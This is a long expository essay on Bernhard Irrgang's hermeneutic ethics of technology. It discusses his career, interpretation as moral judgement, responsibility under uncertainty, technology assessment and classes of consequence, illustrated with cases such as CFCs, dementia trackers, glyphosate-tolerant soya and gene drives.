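# Bernhard Irrgang's hermeneutic ethics and responsibility for technology

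## Irrgang's work and the problem he addressed

Bernhard Irrgang (1953–2024) was a German philosopher of technology. He held the chair in the philosophy of technology at the Technical University of Dresden from 1993 to 2019, and wrote on the environment, medicine, genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and robotics. He called his position in ethics hermeneutic, meaning that it treats moral judgement as a skill of interpreting situations and orienting oneself in them. He applied it to technologies whose consequences nobody can know in advance and for which many people share responsibility.

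### Life and writings

Irrgang came to the study of technology through theology and genetics. At Würzburg he studied philosophy, Catholic theology, German literature and Indology, and wrote a doctoral thesis on scepticism in the Enlightenment, according to the curriculum vitae on TU Dresden's *Inhaber* page. From 1986 to 1991 he worked at the University of Munich's institute for moral theology, the branch of theology that deals with right conduct. From 1988 to 1993 he also taught the philosophy of biotechnology and bioethics at the Gene Center in Martinsried, near Munich. He earned a second doctorate, in theology, in 1991. He took up the Dresden chair on 1 October 1993 and only completed his habilitation, the qualification German universities traditionally expect of a professor, at Bamberg three years later.

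Dresden's institute of philosophy was then a year old. Rohbeck (2024), in *Obituary for Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang*, counts Irrgang among its first professors and says he helped the new humanities faculty start working with the existing science and engineering faculties. He did this partly as head of the Centre for Interdisciplinary Technology Research. The dates of that post are uncertain. Rohbeck places it at the beginning of Irrgang's Dresden years, and an author's note from 1996 already gives him the title, but the university's curriculum vitae lists him as director from 1999 to 2002.

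From 1996 he was also an ethics adviser to a foundation for research on human tissue and cells. He belonged to a discussion group on long-term responsibility between 2001 and 2003, and to a committee on technology and interculturality at the VDI, the association of German engineers, from 2002 to 2005. Illness ended his teaching. He spent the winter semester of 2018/19 in hospital and retired on 1 April 2019, according to TU Dresden's *Willkommen an der Professur für Technikphilosophie*. He died on 7 February 2024, according to RelBib's library authority record, *Irrgang, Bernhard 1953-2024*.

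Rohbeck credits Irrgang with almost thirty monographs, ranging from the methods of engineering knowledge to a cultural theory of technology. They also include an ethics that, according to Rohbeck, was guided by the Christian image of the human being. Some of the books concern particular technologies. *Posthumanes Menschsein?*, for example, reviews the main positions on AI, robotics and human genetics and concludes that technical development should aim at intelligent cooperation with machines, because replacing human beings is not a defensible goal.

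Two of Irrgang's books are about the ethics itself. Judging by its title, *Praktische Ethik aus hermeneutischer Sicht* ("Practical ethics from a hermeneutic point of view") belongs to practical ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with concrete problems. *Hermeneutische Ethik*, subtitled "Pragmatic-ethical orientation in technological societies", is a systematic treatise of about 240 pages. It begins with interpretation as a moral art, turns to human practice and its use of tools, and then discusses technological power, risk and globalisation. The closing chapter covers everyday morality and the ethical competence of experts in public debate.

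Irrgang wrote several shorter pieces alongside these books. His essay on the dimensions of the concept of responsibility appeared in the journal *Ethica* in 1994. In the sixteen pages of *Von der Technologiefolgenabschätzung zur Technologiegestaltung* ("From technology assessment to the shaping of technology"), Irrgang (1996) set out a programme for interpreting technology. Irrgang (2000) returned to the connection between hermeneutics and ethics in *Hermeneutik und Ethik*. He was still using the label late in his career, in a 2017 chapter titled *Ethische Hermeneutik zwischen technologischer Globalisierung und ökonomisch-utilitaristischem Diktat* ("Ethical hermeneutics between technological globalisation and the economic-utilitarian diktat"), published in a volume on international business.

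### What hermeneutics is

Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. It developed as a way to read difficult, important texts, especially scripture and law, and philosophers later extended it to actions and practices. Its best-known idea is that understanding the parts of something helps us understand the whole, and vice versa.

Suppose a woman receives a message from her upstairs neighbour saying, "Thanks for the music last night." If the neighbour complains about every footstep, it is a reproach; if the neighbour enjoys a party, it is thanks. To understand the message, she therefore needs some idea of what the neighbour is like. But she formed that idea by interpreting earlier messages, looks and remarks on the stairs. When the neighbour then writes to ask for the name of the pianist, she changes her mind about both the first message and the neighbour.

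Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle. Everyone has to begin with some picture of the whole. The circle does little harm in practice as long as a new part can still change that picture, although it looks like a fallacy because the parts and the whole depend on each other. A reader who has permanently decided that the neighbour is hostile will take the question about the pianist for sarcasm too, and will learn nothing.

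Irrgang wanted to apply hermeneutics to tools. In the 1996 essay, he granted that it is traditionally a method of the humanities, but he thought it could also serve a science of instrumental and experimental action. His example is a hammer. While it hangs on the wall, it has no purpose and may be called value-neutral. Once a carpenter uses it to build a roof truss, it has a context of use and a purpose, and one can evaluate it. In a murderer's hand, the same hammer stands in another context and takes on another meaning. A tool's moral character therefore depends on what people are doing with it.

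The hammer is a convenient example because it leaves many uses open. An anti-personnel mine leaves far fewer, and it would be odd to call one neutral just because it is in a warehouse. Irrgang's account can partly accommodate this. He held that an artefact's construction does not determine its uses, and that the interpreter has to work them out from both how it is built and how the social groups that might use it are organised. For a mine, the interpreter can rely mostly on how it is built.

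### Verdicts from principles and verdicts from cases

Irrgang's position is easier to understand when compared with more familiar ways of reaching an ethical verdict. Suppose a hospital stores tissue removed during operations, and years later a laboratory asks for the samples to sequence their genes. May the hospital hand them over?

Principle-based ethics derives verdicts on cases from general principles stated in advance. Here the principle might be that researchers may use material from a person's body only if that person has agreed. The factual premise is that the patients signed a form for the operation and for nothing else. It follows that the hospital must refuse. This procedure has the merit of treating like cases alike, and anyone who dislikes the result can see which premise to dispute.

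The difficulty is in the middle step. Suppose the form did contain a line about "scientific purposes", and the patients signed it when gene sequencing was slow and rare. Did they agree to this? The principle requires agreement but does not settle what counts as agreement to something nobody had in mind. One can add a more specific principle for old forms, but the same question would arise about it.

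Casuistry starts instead with particular cases on which people already have a settled opinion. Nearly everyone accepts that a medical school needs consent before it dissects a body, and that a barber need not ask before sweeping up hair. The casuist asks which of these the stored tissue resembles more, and in which respects. Like the hair, it is something the patient has left behind and will not miss, but like the body, it reveals things about the patient and the patient's relatives that they may want to keep private. If privacy is what matters in this request, the body is the better precedent and the laboratory has to ask for consent.

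Casuistry doesn't require agreement on theory, because people who disagree about why consent matters can still agree about cases in the dissecting room. But it needs precedents, and a new technology has few. Its similarities to earlier cases also support different conclusions, and deciding which similarities are relevant already depends on an understanding of the situation.

Both procedures rely on an interpretation that they do not supply, and providing it is the main task of a hermeneutic ethics. Irrgang shared this approach with Braunschweig, whose *Ethik als Existenzhermeneutik* holds that ethics is first about understanding moral thought and only secondarily about justifying it. The introduction to Irrgang's *Hermeneutische Ethik* includes a section on a concrete ethics "beyond casuistry and case histories", followed by one on the stance he called both-and (*Sowohl – als auch*).

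Irrgang still had a use for deduction. His 1996 essay describes the hermeneutics of technology as a way of joining descriptive and ethical judgements in a practical syllogism. The hospital's argument has the same form, since it derives a verdict from a norm and a description. Irrgang wrote in the essay that the method advances from interpretations to evaluations. His disagreement with principle-based ethics therefore concerns where the description comes from and how much it contributes to the moral judgement. A defender of principles can rightly reply that good practitioners have always taken care over the description. This narrows the gap between the two positions, but a difference remains because the defender will usually regard the principle as fixed before interpretation begins.

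### Responsibility as a relation

Responsibility has four parts: who is responsible, what they are responsible for, whom they answer to, and the standard they are judged by. A plumber who connects a gas boiler, for example, is responsible for the joint and answers to the householder, and if necessary to a court, under the safety rules of the trade. If the joint leaks, all four parts are clear, so responsibility is easy to settle.

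The history of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, shows how quickly this can change. Chemists in the United States developed these gases around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Over the following decades manufacturers also put them into spray cans and plastic foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production.

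It is hard to say who is responsible for the damage to the ozone layer. The inventors wanted a safe refrigerator and never filled a spray can. The company that filled the cans bought a lawful product with an excellent safety record, and the customer released a few grams of it in a bathroom. It is just as hard to say what each of them is responsible for, because the harm is the sum of countless releases over half a century, and no single can thins the ozone layer by a measurable amount.

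A householder with a leaking boiler knows whom to call, but someone who develops skin cancer decades after CFCs escaped on another continent does not. Some of the people affected had not even been born when the gas escaped. It is also hard to decide what standard to judge responsibility by. The tests of 1930 covered fire and poison, and CFCs did very well on them. A test that included ozone came only after most of the people involved had made their decisions, so each of them could truthfully say they had done their job.

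In the 1996 essay, Irrgang argued that technological development now takes so long and crosses so many borders that the number of institutions and actors involved has multiplied, and that steering it from outside is becoming less and less likely. He thought individual actors still mattered, and wrote of a return of the actor. They matter because they can justify an interpretation and win acceptance for it as legitimate in public debate, which gives them some influence, though a modest one.

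Irrgang thought that forecasting a technology's consequences is limited in principle, as well as by the forecasters' skill. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, grew out of the hope that people could use better forecasts to learn what they will have to answer for before they act. Some subsystems are predictable under specific conditions. But Irrgang agreed with the chemist Friedrich Cramer that nobody can predict where the course of a fundamentally complex system, such as an entire biotope, will branch, even from strictly deterministic starting conditions and with every parameter known. He counted science itself as another such system. The history of CFCs supports him on this point. By 1974 two chemists could work out what the gases would do, but in 1930 nobody could have forecast the research that made their calculation possible.

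Irrgang objected to a rule that people might fall back on when forecasts fail, which is to prevent harm even when it is uncertain that the harm will occur. He called this the traditional rationalist approach and argued that leaving something undone also needs a justification, particularly when the technology could solve an urgent problem. In 1930 a strict rule of caution would have kept methyl chloride in people's kitchens. Few defenders of precaution hold so strict a rule, and most would weigh the known danger of the old refrigerant gases against the unknown danger of the new one. But the rule alone can't settle that comparison, so they would still have to judge the situation.

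Engineers, firms and legislators have to decide about a technology while its consequences are still uncertain, and they will have to answer for refusing it as well as for adopting it. Irrgang asks how they can judge the technology and take responsibility for it when neither fixed principles nor reliable forecasts settle the matter.

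## Moral judgement as the interpretation of situations

When neither a principle nor a forecast settles what to do, people still have to work out what kind of situation they are in, and Irrgang put that task at the centre of his ethics. The chapter titles of his *Hermeneutische Ethik* (2007) name the parts of the theory. He argued for related ideas in the 1996 essay on technology assessment and in a chapter on improving healthy brains with drugs and implants, published in Maring's *Bereichsethiken im interdisziplinären Dialog* (2014), a volume on the branches of applied ethics.

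### Finding one's bearings

The first chapter of *Hermeneutische Ethik* presents hermeneutic ethics as an art of finding one's bearings. A walker with an accurate map still has to work out where she is on it. Stegmaier, in *Hermeneutik der ethischen Orientierung*, finds the same gap in Kant. For Kant, reason is the faculty of principles, which orders particular cases under a highest law. But to act in the world, reason also needs orientation, and for that it has to rely on clues from outside itself.

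Finding one's bearings differs from intuition, though the two are easily confused, because other people can check the landmarks it relies on. A walker can name the church tower and the bend in the river she went by, so a companion can tell her if she has the wrong tower. If she had only a hunch about the way, the companion would have nothing to correct.

In the 2014 chapter, Irrgang thought the usual guides to moral judgement were missing. Experience could not replace them, because neuroscience was advancing too fast and was changing how people understand themselves. He complained that ethicists often discuss only the choice of means. He wanted them also to examine the aim of a technology, and to ask whether people can want the way it would change their picture of the human being and of their society.

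Irrgang's treatment of brain chips shows how a concrete ethics might work without relying on precedent. The chip he considered reads signals from the brain and uses them to move an artificial arm. He described what happens when the arm moves, whereas a casuist would look for a settled case, perhaps the heart pacemaker or the lobotomy. The chip drives the arm, but the person decides to reach for a cup and coordinates the reaching. He therefore held that the chip changes part of the body but leaves the embodied person who acts intact. In his view the chip does not yet violate human dignity, but keeping an isolated brain alive in a tank would, because it would replace the whole body through which a person lives.

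Irrgang's verdict is clear, but it depends on a philosophy of mind. He acknowledged that people who think the mind is identical with brain processes will describe the chip as an intervention in the person. They have no reason to accept his conclusion until Irrgang shows that their view of the mind is wrong.

### Fit and practice

*Hermeneutische Ethik* also has a section on personal freedom, the fit of an action to its situation, and moral attribution, which means holding someone answerable for what they did. Fit differs from expedience. Taking a stimulant before an examination may be expedient for the candidate, but whether it is fitting depends on the examination's purpose.

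Irrgang discussed this case in the 2014 chapter, drawing on a German technology assessment report. A ban on such drugs seems justified where the activity is meant to test knowledge or mental performance, as in examinations and music competitions. It is harder to defend in a business negotiation between two teams, where the drug, its effects and the wish to outdo a rival are the same but nobody is trying to measure unaided ability.

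Irrgang judged deep brain stimulation, which treats illness through electrodes in the brain, similarly. He considered it justified for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. His main concern was whether the treatment takes away the patient's autonomy, and with it moral responsibility. He held that all human action depends on biology and is free only to some degree, so an intervention in the brain does not automatically abolish freedom. He would accept a temporary loss of autonomy but not a permanent one, and he wanted doctors to weigh the risks of leaving the patient untreated.

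Judgements like these take skill, which people acquire through practice. Irrgang gave a section of the book to everyday practice in Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both began with what people do before they theorise about it. Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. A carpenter reaches for it as something to drive nails with, without first observing an object of a certain weight and then assigning it a use. Driving nails is already part of building, which serves the need for shelter.

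Wittgenstein asked how anyone manages to follow a rule. If people had to interpret every rule before applying it, they would also have to interpret the interpretation, and so on without end. The regress stops because people have learned a shared way of acting. This helps a hermeneutic ethics by explaining how someone can judge well without a complete rulebook. It also limits such an ethics, because some actions don't involve interpretation. A nurse can catch a falling patient without interpreting anything. She has to interpret when the usual way of acting no longer works, for instance when the patient pushes her hand away.

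Irrgang had a similar view of technical knowledge in 1996. He described it as know-how that people acquire by handling things and can reflect on within certain limits. In 2014 he added that, according to research on learning, people learn what is general by working through examples and forming the rules themselves.

### The both-and stance

The introduction to *Hermeneutische Ethik* places the both-and stance between pragmatism and postphenomenology. Pragmatists judge ideas by the consequences of acting on them. Postphenomenologists study how technologies shape experience, for example how an ultrasound image changes what expectant parents think they have to decide. *Bernhard Irrgang* (Tripathi, 2011), a collection of essays by a researcher from Irrgang's department, lists him alongside the pragmatist Larry Hickman and the postphenomenologists Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek.

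Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, defends a similar combination of phenomenology, which describes experience, and the hermeneutic view that language, symbols and society have already shaped that experience. Romele wants this hermeneutics to be pragmatic and partly realist, and distinguishes it from Heidegger's and Hans-Georg Gadamer's theories of being.

Irrgang's dispute with the social philosopher Jürgen Habermas shows how a both-and stance differs from a compromise that gives each side part of what it wants, although the 1996 essay does not use the name "both-and". Habermas had separated work, or instrumental action, in which people apply technical rules to reach a goal, from communicative action, in which they follow norms that all of them recognise. Irrgang thought this was the wrong basic distinction for a theory of technology. Anyone who considers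 instrumental action suspect in itself and communicative action good in itself is drawing a moral conclusion from a description.

Irrgang wanted to examine how technology and communication interlock. Inventing a machine involves a great deal of communication, while working on an assembly line leaves little room for it. Irrgang attributed this lack of room to how people organise the work as well as to the machinery. Technology has sometimes strengthened people's ability to communicate and sometimes destroyed it, so calling it "instrumental" doesn't tell us which effect it will have.

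The risk in such a stance is that its holder never has to give anything up. In his later work *Handling technical Power*, Irrgang (2014) applied phenomenology and hermeneutics to the models and images that guide how people handle technology. The publisher advertises the book with praise from a review by Siby George (2017, *Bernhard Irrgang*), who called its arguments "important, provocative, positive and critical". George also doubted that any other single book in the field merges so many divergent perspectives so smoothly. Publishers pick the kindest lines, so the praise is weak evidence of what George thought of the book as a whole. A smooth merger is also only a virtue if the perspectives agree, because when a pragmatist and a phenomenologist would decide a case differently, one of their views has to be set aside.

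### From the hammer to a verdict

Irrgang used the example of a hammer, which can hang on a wall, build a roof or kill someone, to argue against two kinds of theory. Max Weber had held that scientific and technical instruments are value-neutral, while older phenomenological and ontological theories implied that a tool embodies a purpose or value of its own. Irrgang agreed with Weber that the hammer is neutral, but only while it hangs on the wall. He could answer the older theories by pointing out that people judge the same hammer differently when a carpenter uses it than when a murderer does.

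But the murderer's case involves more than a change of context. Irrgang described the hammer as an instrument "of war or murder", and the two differ morally. A bystander who sees one person strike another with a hammer has to find out whether this is murder, self-defence or combat, and calling it murder already applies a norm about killing. The interpretation of a situation therefore has to be connected to a norm, and Irrgang calls this connection the practical syllogism.

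The hospital's argument about stored tissue has a form that goes back to Aristotle. Irrgang brought up this form in 1996 to answer the claim that only a cultural approach can connect moral judgements with empirical ones. He did not write out the premises, so the following example is not his. A care home puts location trackers in the shoes of residents with dementia.

1. A care home must not restrict residents' movements more than their safety requires.
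2. When a resident walks into the garden, the tracker sets off an alarm and staff bring the resident back.
3. The garden is fenced and safe, and staff fetch residents because it saves looking for them at mealtimes.
4. This use of the tracker restricts residents more than their safety requires.
5. The home must not use the tracker in this way.

The rule about safety is the norm. Anyone could film the alarm and the walk back indoors, but an interpreter has to infer the reason for them from the fence, the staff rota and the hour at which the alarms cluster. In another home, staff who used to lock the front door now let residents walk to the shops, because the tracker lets them find anyone who gets lost. The argument no longer holds there, even though the tracker and the norm are the same.

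Mieth (2002), in *Sozialethik als hermeneutische Ethik*, a related programme from Christian social ethics, argues that the description supplies an empirical premise, which conditions the moral judgement but does not justify it. No fact about a fence yields a "must not" without the norm. Irrgang's remark that his method advances from interpretations to evaluations is therefore misleading if it suggests that interpretation alone is enough to justify an evaluation. Mieth also notes that a moral judgement seldom falls under a single norm. Here the residents' privacy matters too, as does the fear of a daughter whose father once spent a night in a ditch.

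Interpretation also begins before the second premise. Maring describes the whole application of ethics as a repeated process of interpretation with feedback. Even deciding what the problem is involves theories and values. In the care home, someone first had to see the trackers as a question about freedom, whereas the manager may have treated them as a matter of lost property.

A sound syllogism does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Irrgang rejected the Socratic view that people who see what is right will do it, and wanted research on motives and on the still unknown relation between attitudes and actions.

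### When interpretations conflict

Suppose the manager says that the trackers keep residents safe, and the daughter says that they imprison her father. If moral judgement consists in interpreting a situation, both have made a moral judgement, and the method seems to have produced either two conflicting verdicts or none.

Irrgang replied in the 1996 essay that interpretations of technology are social constructions and that people should deal with conflicts between them by argument. Legitimate interpretations, he wrote, begin to emerge from that process. He denied that society shapes every interpretation completely, because there are rules for constructing an interpretation scientifically and people can analyse how others use arguments. Arguing in this way helps considerably in the care home. If the records show that residents go out half as often as they did before the trackers arrived, the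 manager has to explain the drop.

But argument has to stop somewhere, and Irrgang allowed that people may set its limits, whether arbitrarily, by consensus or on rational grounds. A relativist would expect an arbitrary limit. If the manager decides that only accidents are up for discussion, that decision rules out the daughter's concerns before she can raise them.

Irrgang's 2014 chapter shows how much agreement he hoped for. He looked at brain enhancement from the standpoints of research ethics, the ethics of technology and medical ethics. The ethics of technology favours improving human abilities so long as people do not harm themselves. Traditional medical ethics starts from illness, which makes treating healthy people suspect. A concern in research ethics is how little anyone knows about the brain. Irrgang rejected the transhumanist fantasy of dissolving the human being into technology,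 accepted that intelligent devices might amplify human intelligence, and urged caution. His position excludes the transhumanist extreme but leaves many moderate views open. In his defence, principles do not settle such disagreements either, since the manager and the daughter could both accept the rule about safety and still disagree.

### Criticising a practice

A different worry is that people who judge from within a practice will find it normal. If a care home has always locked its doors at six, its staff will think a good nurse is one who remembers to lock them. A critic of the practice therefore seems to need a principle from outside it.

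Irrgang has two answers to this. He thought people could, within limits, reflect on their know-how, and he demanded that they question whether their uses of technology and the assumptions behind them are legitimate. Mieth offers a stronger reply. People often notice an injustice by feeling indignant, before they can state the norm that has been broken. Mieth, following the theologian Edward Schillebeeckx, calls this a contrast experience. A new nurse who hears a resident rattling the handle may begin to criticise the practice without any theory. She can also appeal to its purpose, since the home claims to care for the people it locks in.

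This works for practices with a decent purpose, but it does not help much with a slave ship, whose crew could become more skilled and more reflective and still be slavers. Judging such a practice requires a standard from outside it. In the 2014 chapter, Irrgang took that standard, human dignity, from Kant and argued that people may not use others in ways that destroy the biological basis of their subjectivity and moral freedom. He added that where dignity is inalienable, even consent does not make everything permissible, and nobody may torture a person who asks for it. The slave ship example is therefore an objection only to an ethics based solely on practice, which Irrgang did not hold. But he also denied that dignity alone is enough. Concrete norms do not follow from it, he wrote, without further thought about what human beings are.

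### Where the standards come from

That further thought is open to suspicion, because the interpreter may be reading Christian beliefs into each situation. According to Rohbeck's obituary of Irrgang, a Christian image of the human being guided his ethics. Irrgang had a doctorate in theology, and the 1996 essay appeared in a yearbook of Christian social science.

Neither the essay nor the chapter rests on a religious premise. The 2014 chapter takes its account of human nature from the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who held that human beings are artificial by nature because they cannot live without making things. Irrgang concluded that humans have potentials but no fixed nature, and that they have to keep searching for what it means to be human, partly through technology. This makes it hard to derive norms from a created order. *Intersubjectivity, “Other Intelligences” and the Philosophical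 Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction* likewise traced questions of validity to the embodied human subject, not to nature.

A religious background may still have influenced what Irrgang found plausible, and the inalienable dignity of the 2014 chapter would fit religious teaching, but the origin of a belief does not decide whether it is true. The more serious point does not depend on religion. Irrgang brought a view of the human being to his interpretations rather than deriving it from them. In 1996 he had himself listed basic anthropological assumptions among the things that every interpretation presupposes. His answer was to state those assumptions openly and argue about them. This is a fair response to the charge that he smuggled them in, though he thereby concedes that interpretation alone does not supply the standards.

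### Values that change with the technology

In the care-home example, people argued about the description while the norm stayed fixed. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, doubts that norms do stay fixed. Kudina's moral hermeneutics is the study of how people make moral sense of things together with their technologies and surroundings. Its main claim is that technologies change the values by which people judge those technologies. Glass office doors, for instance, lead people to expect transparency at work and to value privacy less, and staff begin to behave as if someone were always watching. The doors have therefore already influenced the staff by the time anyone asks them whether the doors are acceptable.

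The hammer example doesn't cover this, because Irrgang evaluated the hammer by what someone does with it, while the doors affect people who are not trying to do anything with them. The rest of his work comes closer to Kudina. In 1996 he included unintended effects in the analysis of use and asked how a technology transforms everyday life. In 2014 he wrote that neuroscience changes the values people rely on when they consider changing their brains, and he spoke of technology-induced value change.

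Kudina and Irrgang respond differently to the way values change with technology. Kudina investigates the change empirically, by studying how particular people interpret particular devices, and admits that it creates a problem for ethics, because it is unclear how values that develop along with technologies can guide design. Irrgang kept one limit fixed, the protection of the bodily basis of freedom, and allowed the rest to change. Ten years after the trackers arrive, families may regard a home without them as negligent, and their idea of what safety requires will have become stricter. Irrgang's limit would still forbid sedating residents permanently to keep them in their chairs, but it would not help the families judge whether their new idea of safety is an improvement.

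## Judging a technology whose consequences are uncertain

Parliaments often have to decide about a technology before anyone has experience with it. Technology assessment began as a way to help them. The United States Congress created an office for it in 1972. A year later the Christian Democrats, then in opposition in West Germany, proposed a similar institution for the Bundestag. According to Irrgang, they wanted an early-warning system for technical developments that might go wrong. Politicians came to regard the idea as a tool of the opposition, and the Bundestag had no permanent office until 1990. Meanwhile it left much of the steering of technology to outside bodies, such as the standards institute and the engineers' association, mainly because it lacked the expertise.

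### The trouble with assessment

In the 1996 essay, Irrgang argued that the methods of technology assessment were faulty, but he doubted that this was the main reason it had so little political effect. The founders of technology assessment had hoped that science would make political decisions more rational. Irrgang replied that nobody can analyse a technology's consequences without also evaluating them, so an objective assessment is impossible.

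Many assessments rely on computer simulations, which combine uncertain knowledge, uncertain units of measurement and people's preferences in one model. If politicians can't check how the model produced its result, they in effect leave the decision to it. Irrgang wanted several disciplines to work together on such studies and to develop rules of thumb for checking whether the size of a simulation's results is plausible. For example, a minister who can't follow a traffic model can still question a forecast that puts more cars on a new road than there are drivers in the region.

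Irrgang saw limits to predicting complex systems that better models would not overcome. His argument is stronger against forecasts of a particular course of events than against forecasts of averages. Anyone can predict that July in Dresden will be warmer than January, even without knowing whether it will rain on a given day. An assessor may likewise be able to estimate how many accidents a new kind of vehicle will cause without knowing where they will happen. Irrgang's exception for subsystems covers some such cases.

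He also objected to the indicators that assessors use for social effects, especially those for risk. Engineers usually calculate risk from probabilities, but most people's judgement of it depends on their motives and their social, political and cultural surroundings. Whether they accept a risk therefore depends on how they perceive it.

From 1991 to 1993, the Social Science Center in Berlin ran an assessment of crops that tolerate weedkiller, with representatives of industry, science, public authorities and environmental groups. Gill (1996) reports in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte* that the majority concluded that genetic engineering posed no "special risks". The environmental groups withdrew because they could not support the results. More data might have narrowed the disagreement, but whether a risk is special also depends on what it is compared with. The risks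 of a genetically engineered crop may seem ordinary compared with those of a conventionally bred crop sprayed with the same chemical, but less so compared with those of an unsprayed field.

The last difficulty is timing, because assessors usually need a prototype, and by the time one exists, its developers may have spent so much that stopping no longer seems possible. The British writer David Collingridge had described this dilemma in 1980. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) explains that people know too little about a technology while they can still change it easily, and find it hard to change once they know more. Irrgang added that preventing single harms may leave a wrong overall direction unchanged. For instance, a catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust but doesn't change a city where nobody can buy bread without driving.

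### Where technologies come from

If a technology's consequences are hard to study, its origins might be easier. Sociologists who research technology genesis treat technology as the product of social processes. They study how small inventions and new combinations of familiar parts become established, which actors prevail at which stage, and with what vision.

Such a vision is called a guiding image, or *Leitbild*. A German example, though not one of Irrgang's, is the "car-friendly city" of the post-war decades. Irrgang adopted an account by the sociologist Meinolf Dierkes and colleagues, in which guiding images have three functions. They stimulate thinking, as when a planner with the car-friendly city in mind sees a tram line as a wasted lane. They motivate individuals. They also help groups with different kinds of knowledge, such as road engineers, shopkeepers and mayors, cooperate when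 they otherwise would not.

Guiding images are awkward tools for a government. They depend on consensus and go in and out of fashion, and a ministry cannot create one because they arise where different cultures of knowledge meet. Irrgang still valued them because they set a broad goal and leave several paths to it open for discussion, whereas strict regulation can cover only fairly narrow areas.

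He nevertheless found genesis research insufficient, and complained that it was almost as preoccupied with artefacts as technology assessment was. This is a little unfair, since by his own account its practitioners also study how people use technologies and make them their own. His better objection is that explaining how a guiding image prevailed does not establish whether it should have. A sociologist can explain why planners in the 1950s embraced the car-friendly city, but someone still has to ask whether it was legitimate to plan cities for drivers and how this affected people without cars.

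### Reading a technology in use

Irrgang therefore proposed starting from the uses of a technology and the assumptions behind them. In his hermeneutics of technology, social systems that use artefacts count as texts. He thought this was permissible because such systems use artefacts for a purpose, and purposes can be interpreted.

The interpreter needs three kinds of knowledge. The crops that the Berlin assessors argued about illustrate them, though Irrgang did not use this example. The first is how the artefact is built. In the best-known variety, a gene from a soil bacterium gives soya plants an enzyme that the weedkiller glyphosate cannot block. The second is how people may use it. Farmers can spray a whole field every year after the crop has come up. The third is some idea of what may follow from that use, such as which weeds will survive the spraying and multiply.

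Irrgang wanted interpreters to look for key factors, the few features that matter most for the purpose in question. He thought a complete description was unnecessary. Nobody can describe a farming region completely, and it would change while they tried. For the soya, the key factors might include how many neighbouring farms rely on the same weedkiller, whether farmers rotate their crops, and how much they trust the seed company's advice. Irrgang considered it an advantage of his approach that it could include qualitative factors such as trust, which is hard to enter into a formal model.

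But the essay gives no procedure for choosing the key factors. The chemists who tested CFCs for flammability and toxicity chose the right factors for judging whether they were safe in a refrigerator, but their tests could not reveal the damage to the ozone layer. Using fewer factors makes an assessment easier to understand and criticise, which addresses the complaint about opaque simulations, but the assessment can still miss a factor that nobody thought of.

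Irrgang divided the assessment of a technology into analysis, prognosis and evaluation. Analysis describes everyday life with technology, including the metaphors that shape it, such as the "blue planet", an image that came from space travel and influences how people think about nature. Prognosis usually starts from what is known about a technology's origins and partly extends it into the future. Evaluation then uses the practical syllogism to connect the description to norms. Irrgang wanted evaluation to consider where a technology is heading as well as its risks, guided by images of ecological and social compatibility. He also wanted it to treat goals as directions that people can follow by different routes.

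### Three classes of consequence

For the work of prognosis, Irrgang distinguished three classes of consequence:

- **Really possible** consequences occur where the deterministic, mechanical theories of natural science still apply, at least approximately.
- **Hypothetically possible** consequences arise from many interconnected factors, so that scientific methods can predict them only to a limited extent.
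- **Paradigmatic** consequences change the conditions under which other consequences arise. They include changes in world views and guiding images.

He gave no example that covers all three, so the one here is this report's own. American farmers began to plant glyphosate-tolerant soya in 1996. One really possible consequence was that the soya would survive a given dose of glyphosate and most weeds would die. Chemists and plant breeders could work this out and test it in a greenhouse.

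It was hypothetically possible that weeds would become resistant to glyphosate. Whether they did depended on their genetics, but also on soya prices, advertising and what neighbouring farmers were spraying. In the 1990s weed scientists disagreed about how likely resistance was. About ten years later, farmers in the American South were fighting a pigweed that glyphosate no longer killed.

The paradigmatic consequence was that many farmers came to see weed control as something they bought with the seed, under a contract that forbade them to save part of the harvest for sowing. So when glyphosate failed, seed companies sold crops that also tolerated an older weedkiller, dicamba, which then drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged crops there. Someone who had assessed only the original soya plant is unlikely to have considered dicamba drift.

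The classification is useful, but its categories overlap. Really possible and hypothetically possible consequences differ in how well people can predict them, while a consequence is paradigmatic because of its effect on other consequences. The new attitude to weeds was therefore both hypothetical and paradigmatic. Irrgang thought that paradigmatic consequences were mainly of historical interest and that hypothetical risks mattered most in practice. The soya case suggests he underrated paradigmatic consequences, since the damaged crops were a practical problem for farmers.

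### Why doing nothing needs a reason

Irrgang understood a hypothetical risk as a way of interpreting a situation, or at best a model with many uncertainties. He insisted that anyone who appeals to such a risk should have a specific danger in mind, because something might go wrong with any technology, including those already in use.

Irrgang used an argument about omission against strict rules of caution, above all where a technology could solve an urgent problem. He argued that forgoing a technology is also a decision, and that people who make it owe a justification to those who may suffer as a result, just as they would if they had used the technology. He concluded only that we cannot presume refusal to be blameless, not that the technology should go ahead.

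The philosopher Hans Jonas offered the best-known reason for such a presumption in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas thought that modern technology reaches further into the future than anyone can see. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) explains that he wanted people to imagine and fear what they cannot know, an approach he called a heuristics of fear. When forecasts differ, they should listen to those that warn of catastrophe. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Glossar*, a glossary for German teachers, describes how Jonas turned fear from an emotion into a rule of method, and even a duty. He held that people must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*.

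Gene drives make a good test of the two positions. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, so it spreads through a wild population on its own. Biologists have designed drives that could suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. It may be impossible to recall such a drive once it has spread widely, and nobody can be sure how losing the mosquitoes would affect the animals that eat them or the diseases that other insects carry.

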